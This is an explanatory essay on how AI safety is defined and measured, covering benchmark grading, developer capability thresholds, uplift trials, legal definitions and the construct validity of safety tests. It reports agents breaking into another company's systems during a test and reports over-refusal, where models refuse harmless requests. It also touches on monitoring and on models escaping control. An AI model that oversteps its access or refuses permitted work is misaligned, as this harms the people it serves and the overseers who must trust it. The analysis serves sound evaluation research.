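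Most grades in MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark compare a chatbot with a reference system. According to MLCommons, a chatbot earns "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as the reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed target of fewer than 0.1% violating replies. So MLCommons can rank most chatbots without saying what a safe one is, but only because it has already chosen the twelve hazards on which to compare them.

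In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons raised another difficulty, that a climber who always takes the next step upward may end on a minor peak with no route to the summit. Suppose a government pays an armed group to stop its attacks for a year, and the group spends the money on weapons. Measured by attacks, the country is safer this year, but it is in a worse position for the next. Sen's comparison can account for this if the evaluator includes each option's likely consequences. But that requires a forecast, and the parties may disagree about it as much as they do about what "safety" means.

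### Looking for effects without knowing the goals

The methods so far all begin with somebody's idea of what to look for. In a 1972 paper, *Pros and Cons about Goal-Free Evaluation*, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed that an evaluator should sometimes avoid learning what a programme is meant to achieve. While reviewing educational products, he had come to think that the producers' stated goals distracted him. They led him to focus on intended effects and treat all others as "side effects", even though harm to a pupil matters just as much when it is unintended.

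A goal-free evaluator investigates what a programme does and judges its effects against the needs of the people it affects. A colleague may first remove statements of purpose from the programme's documents. Suppose a city puts armed patrols in its railway stations. An evaluator who knows the goal will probably count attacks at stations, while one who knows only that the patrols started in March will have to talk to passengers, shopkeepers, police and residents, and check any available records. The second evaluator might find that thefts fell, that some young men now avoid the trains, and that a fight over extortion moved to the bus terminal. These findings are useful even if the mayor and the mayor's critics disagree about what "safe" means.

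Critics replied that nobody evaluates without goals. Marvin Alkin, another evaluation researcher, argued that an evaluator who ignores a programme's own objectives falls back on wider social goals. Others suspected that the evaluator would substitute personal preferences. Scriven's appeal to needs is meant to prevent this, but people also disagree about needs. They may disagree, for example, about whether passengers need fewer thefts more than young men need to travel without being searched, which is close to the original dispute about safety.

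Evaluating without goals also has a practical problem, which is that a programme has an unlimited number of possible effects and the evaluator has no obvious point at which to stop looking. Another is that an official who paid for a programme with a particular aim is entitled to know whether it achieved that aim. Scriven sensibly addresses this second problem by having the evaluator write down the effects before reading the goals, and then assess the goals too. The goals have to come second because an evaluator who has read them cannot forget them.

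### Choosing an approach

The right approach depends mostly on who will use the result and what they have to decide.

| Decision | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| An agency must classify every case in the same way, as in official statistics or eligibility for compensation | One working definition, with its supplementary rules |
| Parties who disagree about the word must agree on duties or tests, as in a treaty or a purchasing contract | A list of acts or hazards, with a date for revising it |
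| Researchers with different definitions will share one set of data | Recorded attributes and filters |
| Somebody must choose between two available options | A direct comparison, in stated respects |
| A funder suspects that a programme has effects nobody planned | Goal-free evaluation, followed by a check against the goals |

Most evaluations need more than one of these approaches. A health service choosing between two chatbots could compare their AILuminate results for each hazard, which fixes the points of comparison in advance. That benchmark doesn't check whether medical advice is true, so the service would also want clinicians who haven't seen the list of hazards to use both chatbots for a few weeks and report anything that worries them.

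## Setting a testable threshold for a dangerous capability

A health service can monitor a chatbot in its clinics and make changes as problems appear, but a developer that fears its model could help somebody make a biological weapon has to decide in advance how much ability would be too much. Several leading developers therefore publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires further safeguards or other action. A threshold is a working definition, and a company may have to delay a product because of how its staff interpret one word in it.

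### From a feared harm to a rule

Turning a fear into a rule takes five steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, includes all five, and its treatment of biological and chemical weapons is an example.

1. A threat scenario sets out who might do harm and how. OpenAI's scenario is that terrorists without a state behind them use known biological or chemical agents.
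2. A capability threshold describes what a model would have to do to make that scenario more likely. OpenAI's "High" threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, people with basic relevant training, in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what they could get anyway, for which OpenAI takes the tools of 2021.
3. A test produces evidence about the model. OpenAI's tests cover, among other things, how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work.
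4. A trigger is a result that leads to action. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores which suggest that a model may have crossed the line.
5. A rule for unclear results covers everything in between. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group can decide that the model has crossed, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research.

Much of the difficulty is that the threshold concerns what people could do with the model, while most tests examine the model alone. A more direct test is the uplift study, which appears in *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already have. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and another group only web search, ask both to complete steps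 of a laboratory protocol, and compare the results.

Uplift studies are slow, so developers mostly rely on quicker tests and try to make them severe. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software it has. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw on the same model. A high score can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a low score can't show that it lacks one. The committee also looks beyond the scores and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". So the number that looks like the threshold is only evidence about it. (Whether such tests measure what their names suggest is a separate problem.)

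Testability also affects which dangers get a threshold at all. Being measurable is one of the conditions a capability must meet before OpenAI formally tracks it. In April 2025, OpenAI placed nuclear weapons in a lower category for research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It dropped persuasion altogether because it did not think the risks fitted its criteria. Neither decision means OpenAI found the danger to be small.

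The fixed 2021 baseline matters because comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide cumulative uplift. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with 2021 tools, and that three successive models raise the figure to 7%, 9% and 12%. Each model increases the previous success rate by less than half, so a developer that makes only these comparisons may never find meaningful uplift, even though the third model has more than doubled the 2021 rate.

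### The wording in force

OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 wording in late October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Anthropic's equivalent, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. The table paraphrases the thresholds that are easiest to compare between the two. Italics mark words that require judgement, and CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's short names for its chemical and biological thresholds.

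| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | High: gives novices with *basic* training *meaningful* help, compared with the tools of 2021 | CB-1: can *significantly* help people with *basic* technical backgrounds make and use weapons with *serious potential* for catastrophe |
| Novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a *highly dangerous* new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention | CB-2: can *functionally substitute* for *scarce* experts whom a *well-resourced* team would otherwise have to recruit |
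| AI research | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a *highly performant* engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: is a *superhuman* research scientist, or cuts the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for *several months* | Could replace all the company's research staff at a cost within a factor of five; or progress doubles, or Anthropic *expects* it to, *plausibly* because of automation to a *substantial* degree |

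Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 edition of its framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm at a "severe" scale. AI research has two levels, one for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework also has a level for harmful manipulation, which is close to the subject OpenAI had dropped five months earlier.

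Some of the italicised words are merely vague, and an example can narrow them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of "basic technical backgrounds". "Meaningful" and "significantly" are harder to define because they refer to an amount, and neither company says how much. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Those figures help it choose which dangers to track, but a tester who has watched some novices in a laboratory can't use them to decide whether the model's help was meaningful.

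One critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for cyberattacks was vague because OpenAI wrote it around "automating" attacks, when a model might greatly help human hackers well before it could automate their work. The same critic thought the Critical cyber threshold looked extremely high, but OpenAI judged that a model reached it within a year and a half of publication.

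### What "meaningful" would mean in a trial

Hong and colleagues reported a trial in February 2026 that shows how much depends on the missing size. They recruited 153 novices, gave some of them mid-2025 AI models and others only the internet, and set them laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it. The groups had about the same number of people, so these rates amount to four people and five. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the separate tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

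Each plausible meaning of "meaningful uplift" gives a different answer.

| Meaning | What the trial implies |
|---|---|
| Any gain on a typical task | Probably yes, with a chance of roughly 85%, though the interval also includes a loss |
| A doubling on a typical task | Probably no, though a chance of roughly 13% remains |
| More people completing the whole sequence | No sign of it |

The two percentages come from a rough calculation that treats the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last row calls for caution because only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, the researchers would have expected about ten finishers with AI and five without, a gap that could readily arise by chance.

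If a developer had announced beforehand that a doubling on a typical task counts as meaningful, it could treat the threshold as crossed when the whole interval lies above 2, ruled out when the whole interval lies below 2, and unclear otherwise. This result would be unclear. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so if the true factor is 1.4, the researchers would have needed roughly 480 novices to exclude a doubling. Developers will probably have released stronger models by the time anyone finishes a trial of that size, as they already had when Hong and colleagues published.

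### The statutory terms

Legislators have mostly set numerical thresholds for harm and left developers to set the thresholds for capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

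An attack that killed 200 people with expert help from a model would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 but fall short of OpenAI's "severe harm". Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the words, such as threats to humanity's existence, and deals with the legal definition in separate documents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds, but it doesn't set a level of capability, so a company can comply and still decide what "meaningful" means.

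The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed used the term "critical harm" and a figure of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature later amended the act to follow California's law closely, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027.

The EU AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk". It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and a large-scale threat to fundamental rights could qualify. The act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Officials can check that number far more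 easily than they can check for danger. It is a reasonable trigger for a closer look, but two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do.

OpenAI's leaders have since called for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and favour basing them on perplexity alongside other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. A perplexity limit would be more precise than the word "meaningful", but its connection to harm is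 much less clear.

### Significant help without crossing CB-2

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced actors who wanted to cause harm. But it also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The two statements are compatible because CB-2 is about replacing an expert. In the July wording, Anthropic describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be one that could have consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model could help such a team significantly by saving it months of reading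 and failed experiments, but the team might still need the specialist.

CB-2 is one of the more testable thresholds in use because it specifies the actor, the task and the comparison. In principle, an evaluator could give one team the model and another team the specialist, and see whether the first does as well. Running that experiment with a real weapon would be unethical, so the evaluator has to use harmless proxy tasks and then judge how well a finding that the model can "functionally substitute" for the specialist applies to real weapons.

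The wording of the threshold had also changed. According to its public record of policy revisions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Under that wording, the finding on Mythos 5 would have been a much closer call. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it announced its judgement, saying the new text better described the threat it was concerned about. That is a fair reason, since speeding up a capable team is a different danger from removing the main barrier in its way. The dates alone don't show that the company changed the threshold to suit the model. But a finding of "not crossed" in 2026 isn't based on the same threshold as one in 2025. When a developer changes a threshold, an evaluator can ask for the new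 model's result under both wordings.

### Treating a threshold as crossed unless ruled out

OpenAI's decision on its Astra model shows what a developer can do when tests don't establish whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

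On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. Although it had not finished its tests, it tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all the model's uses as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might act this early. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of extra safeguards, and *M* the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth their cost when *p* × *M* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*M*. If *M* is 100 times *C*, the developer should act whenever the probability is above 1%.

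Experts can agree on what the rule requires without agreeing on what its terms mean. Suppose two experts disagree about how many systems count as "many", so one puts the chance that Astra qualifies at 20% and the other at 60%. Both figures are far above 1%, so the experts can still agree on the safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of them in training. It therefore built a private test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full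 control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not clearly satisfy the wording, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have had further, unpublished evidence, or it may have judged that a model able to break these two could break many others. Both are sensible grounds for caution, but an outsider applying the same threshold to another company's model would not know how many systems to test.

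Acting on the possibility that a model has crossed a threshold can delay development and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some of the company's training, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the threshold and partly in response to an incident in July, in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

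OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Such interruptions take time from users, including defenders trying to find flaws before attackers do.

Precaution can also make the record harder to interpret. If a developer applies the same safeguards to models that have crossed a threshold and to models that might have, it has less reason to find out which is which. Anyone who later counts "models at the Critical level" needs to know whether the developer found the capability or assumed it. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead treated the company's ordinary safeguards as enough only if a model was shown to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That rule still depends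 on a judgement about how far is sufficient, even though it sounds firmer.

It also becomes harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but it admitted that confident answers were becoming harder to reach and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

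### A doubling of research progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research contains a number, but its February 2026 wording was still ambiguous. It referred to AI that would compress two years of progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling how much researchers get done. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

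In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, rather than 18. Doubling what researchers produce wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because other things can hold it back.

METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises the main ones. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in computing power for training. Employees with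 access to the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they overestimated, the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why Anthropic had to say which doubling it meant.

The interval around the estimate of 1.9 includes 2, so the estimate neither establishes nor excludes a doubling. Anthropic had therefore crossed its threshold only if the threshold counts as crossed until a doubling is ruled out. Anthropic's wording also compares the current rate of progress with what it would be without significant contributions from AI. If AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, the earlier rate is too fast to serve as that baseline, and the true ratio is higher than 1.9.

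Over the following days, people applied the threshold to much the same evidence and reached different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration".

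On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment of its new Mythos 5.2 model, saying it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. The next day, it told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Whether the threshold has been met therefore depends on whether it is applied to a particular model or to the company's research as a whole.

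One of the two ways to reach OpenAI's comparable threshold, Critical, requires a new generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or five times as fast. A company working at 1.9 times the old speed would be at or near the threshold in the other policy but far from OpenAI's.

### The measurement critique and the later versions

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh raised many of these problems early. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), she treated the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company used test results and other signs to place each model on a scale of AI Safety Levels. Kasirzadeh asked whether the levels track the risk and whether different assessors would assign the same level, which are standard questions about any such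 scale. She identified six difficulties, all of which are relevant to later versions of the policy.

| Difficulty in the first version | What Anthropic has changed since |
|---|---|
| Several models together may be dangerous when each alone is not | Risk reports now cover all its deployed models |
| The definition covered only harm that a model "directly caused" | The definition no longer has this restriction |
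| The higher safety levels had no upper limit or settled content | Named thresholds and arguments for safety largely replace the levels |
| The figures for a catastrophe had no stated justification | The definition no longer has figures |
| Expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour can miss things | Such attempts are one part of a wider argument |
| Nobody held developers to account for rating a model too low | Outside experts review some risk reports |

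Removing the figures is an odd solution. The first version counted thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh asked why those numbers were chosen and who had the authority to choose them. Nobody has to justify the numbers now, but a company that benefits from a lenient reading has more room for one, which was part of her worry. The change on accountability is more substantial, because METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning with access to private data and publicly disagreed with part of it. Kasirzadeh had also proposed tying developers' financial obligations to the accuracy of their ratings, which would give them a much stronger incentive to be accurate.

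The February 2026 rewrite changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

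Nathan Calvin, whose objections appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accuses Anthropic of giving up its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic replies that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, which is true but weaker than a commitment. This matters when comparing versions, because crossing the same threshold may call for a different response in 2026 than it did in 2025.

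### The case for flexible wording

Developers have reasons for vague wording besides convenience. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this. If the company had defined its threshold as a score on the public benchmark, it would have relied on a test whose answers the model might have seen. It had to invent a new test within weeks.

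Anthropic also found that exact rules could make its work worse. Its first policy required evaluations at least every three months, and in 2024 it completed one round three days late because its staff were improving the tests. The delay broke the policy but led to better evidence. The company extended the interval to six months. It had also promised tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, and then found that nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence.

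These examples are mostly about tests and schedules, so they give good reasons for leaving the choice of benchmark open but much weaker reasons for not specifying how much counts as "meaningful". Anthropic concedes that flexibility has a drawback, since companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy is for outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

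A developer could also define the threshold precisely while allowing the test method to change. Instead of "meaningful help to novices", it could write that the model crosses the threshold if people with an undergraduate degree in biology, using the model without expert supervision, complete a named set of harmless stand-in tasks at least twice as often as similar people using the tools available in 2021. If the uncertainty interval included a doubling, the developer could treat the threshold as crossed until a larger trial ruled a doubling out. It could still change the tasks as laboratory methods changed, provided it published the reason and ran the old and new tasks side by side at least once. Some people would think a doubling too strict and others too lenient, but they would be working from the same definition.

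## Checking that safety tests measure what they are named for

Even a precisely worded threshold depends on the test behind it. If novices with an AI model complete twice as many harmless stand-in tasks as novices without one, somebody still has to show that those tasks resemble the dangerous work. Any test with "safety", "bias" or "refusal" in its name raises the same problem. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the concept it is named for. An evaluator can check it in four steps:

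1. Content: do the test's items cover the working definition, and leave out what doesn't belong to it?
2. Convergent: does the test rank models much as other tests of the same thing do?
3. Discriminant: does it rank them differently from tests of other things?
4. Predictive: do models with better scores cause less harm when people use them?

The content check mostly takes careful reading. The convergent and discriminant checks, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, need scores from many models. The predictive check needs records of what happened after release, so it is the hardest to carry out.

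Many test builders skip all four. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks that found so many contested or missing definitions, also looked for this kind of checking. Branford and Kraft's summary says that a little under half of the benchmarks came with no argument or evidence that they measured the intended concept. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on how AI evaluations fail, reports that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

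### Reading the test against the definition

For the content check, the evaluator compares the test items with the working definition, looking for parts of the definition that no item covers and items that have nothing to do with it. The scoring rule needs the same scrutiny, as AILuminate's reliance on disclaimers in medical advice showed.

A scoring rule can also make a score ambiguous. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a high score is worrying. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave the test to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 666 of 1,000 questions. The scoring rule counted every refusal as a wrong answer. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge and declined to answer. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who fears that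 users will find a way around the refusals.

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a refusal test, even though it would also refuse to explain how to treat a burn. A refusal test therefore needs a companion test of over-refusal, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

The broadest evidence on what safety benchmarks cover comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 81% test only for risks that the designers knew about and specified in advance. 68% test only single exchanges with a model, so they can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. And 79% rely on pass or fail rates, which give an insult the same weight as instructions for making a poison. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason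 for the degrees they use. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as approximate.

A narrow test can still be useful, as long as the name given to its result covers only what the test measures. This is hard to do when the test's title contains the word "safety".

### Comparing rankings with five models

Suppose an evaluator runs two tests labeled as safety tests and one general capability test on five hypothetical models. The evaluator ranks the models on each test, with 1 for the safest model on the safety tests and the most capable on the capability test.

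| Model | Safety test A | Safety test B | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, and there are no ties, the formula is:

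*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

With five models, the bottom of the fraction is 5 × 24, or 120.

- For A and B, the squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 22. The correlation is 1 − 132/120, or −0.1.
- For A and capability, they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.
- For B and capability, they are 1, 16, 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 28. The correlation is 1 − 168/120, or −0.4.

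Safety test A agrees closely with the capability test and not at all with safety test B. The evaluator should therefore suspect that A is largely a capability test, despite its name, and that A and B measure different things. If they do, a developer could choose whichever test its model does better on and truthfully report a good "safety" score.

But five models are too few to prove much. There are 120 ways to rank them, and 8 of those have a correlation of 0.8 or more with A, so a test that ranked models at random would reach that correlation about once in 15 tries. The result is also fragile, because swapping the neighbouring models P and S in B's ranking would raise the correlation between A and B from −0.1 to 0.2.

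A result usually counts as statistically significant if it had less than a one-in-twenty probability of arising by chance. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal meets that standard with five models, while a correlation above about 0.27 or below about -0.27 would be enough with 53 unrelated models. But developers release families of models with similar training, so 53 real models provide less evidence than 53 unrelated ones would.

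### Whether safety tests agree with one another

Desai and colleagues ran these comparisons on 53 models from 31 families, using 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured. Seventeen covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal, bias, privacy, ethics, unsafe behaviour, and the detection of unsafe content.

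The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best model from the middling ones. On the other four, the ranking seemed to depend on whether models gave their answers in the required format. One of these, a reasoning test called bAbI, instructed models to answer in one word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two. As a result, 47 models got all 52 wrong.

Across the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation between tests of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. For refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero. The gap between capability and safety was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old and weak models do not explain it.

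Part of the disagreement comes from how people build the tests. Several bias tests have separate sections on gender and race. If these sections measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender sections of different tests should agree. They agreed far less than the gender and race sections of the same test did, by an average of 0.72.

How a test is graded also mattered. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal, some of which use a language model as the grader. Whether two tests both used such a grader predicted how well they agreed. Once the researchers took this into account, whether the tests shared a concept did not predict agreement. However, format and subject are hard to separate here, because most of the refusal tests use a language model grader and the reasoning tests don't. A multiple-choice version of a refusal test gives a clearer hint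 that format matters, since its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the written refusal tests.

Tests for one pair of safety concepts, refusal and over-refusal, were related as their designers intended. With both scored so that higher is better, their correlation averaged −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore improve a model's refusal score by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, and an evaluator who sees only that score won't notice the added refusals of harmless requests.

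### Whether "harmful refusal" is one thing

A single test can also mix several things together. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single tendency, a model's readiness to decline dangerous or prohibited requests, in the HELM Safety test suite. Four of the suite's five datasets seemed to measure this tendency. On three of them, nearly every model passed nearly every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so the results were hardly any use for distinguishing between models. That left HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, which had an average pass rate of 67%.

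The audit used results for 81 AI models on 398 HarmBench items. If the score reflects a single tendency, one number per model, together with item properties such as difficulty, should be enough to predict which models pass which items. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest, and tried to predict the hidden part. The best statistical model with one number per AI model gave the actual results an average probability of about 72% (a geometric average, calculated from the published error measure). Using three numbers instead, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, raised this to about 77%.

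The copyright items differed most from the others. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, rather than on whether it recognises a request as harmful. These items make up a quarter of the test, which is enough to hide large differences. Take two invented models:

| | Passes on 298 other items | Passes on 100 copyright items | Overall |
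|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| Model Y | 60% | 100% | 70% |

The overall scores are equal, but Model Y fails four times as often on requests about weapons, cybercrime and the like.

Combining different kinds of request into one score can also distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on the overall score, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on each of the three kinds of request, the groups differed on only one item. This is consistent with the overall score mixing different abilities, though the researchers say it doesn't rule out real differences between the companies.

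They conclude that HarmBench doesn't measure a single construct, and the evidence for this is good for the test as it stands. The evidence is weaker that refusing harmful requests is itself more than one tendency. Once they removed the copyright items, separating direct requests from requests in a scenario improved the average probability only from about 75% to 76%, so the remaining items may measure something close to one tendency. The audit also covers only one release of one test, graded by two language models with a strict pass mark, and another grading method might give a different structure.

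### Faulty tests or different meanings

Desai and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that tests with weak agreement are bad tests, because a concept such as bias may have several legitimate parts. One team may test whether a model repeats stereotypes, while another tests whether it makes unequal decisions about loans. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other without either test being wrong.

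Before choosing between these explanations, the evaluator should rule out noise. If a test's rankings change a lot when it is repeated, it won't correlate strongly with any other test. To measure the noise, the evaluator gives each test twice, with fresh items of the same kind, and correlates the two sets of results. If this correlation is *r*₁ for one test and *r*₂ for the other, two tests of exactly the same thing should correlate at roughly √(*r*₁ × *r*₂). With values of 0.8 and 0.5, that is 0.63, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would be about as high as the noise allows, even though it looks mediocre.

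Other evidence can help to separate faulty tests from different meanings:

| What the evaluator does | Result that suggests a faulty test | Result that suggests different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the same questions in another format | The ranking changes | The ranking stays much the same |
| Groups the tests by their written definitions | Tests with the same definition still disagree | Agreement rises within each group |
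| Has experts sort the items without seeing the test's name | They don't recognise the intended concept | They recognise a distinct part of it |
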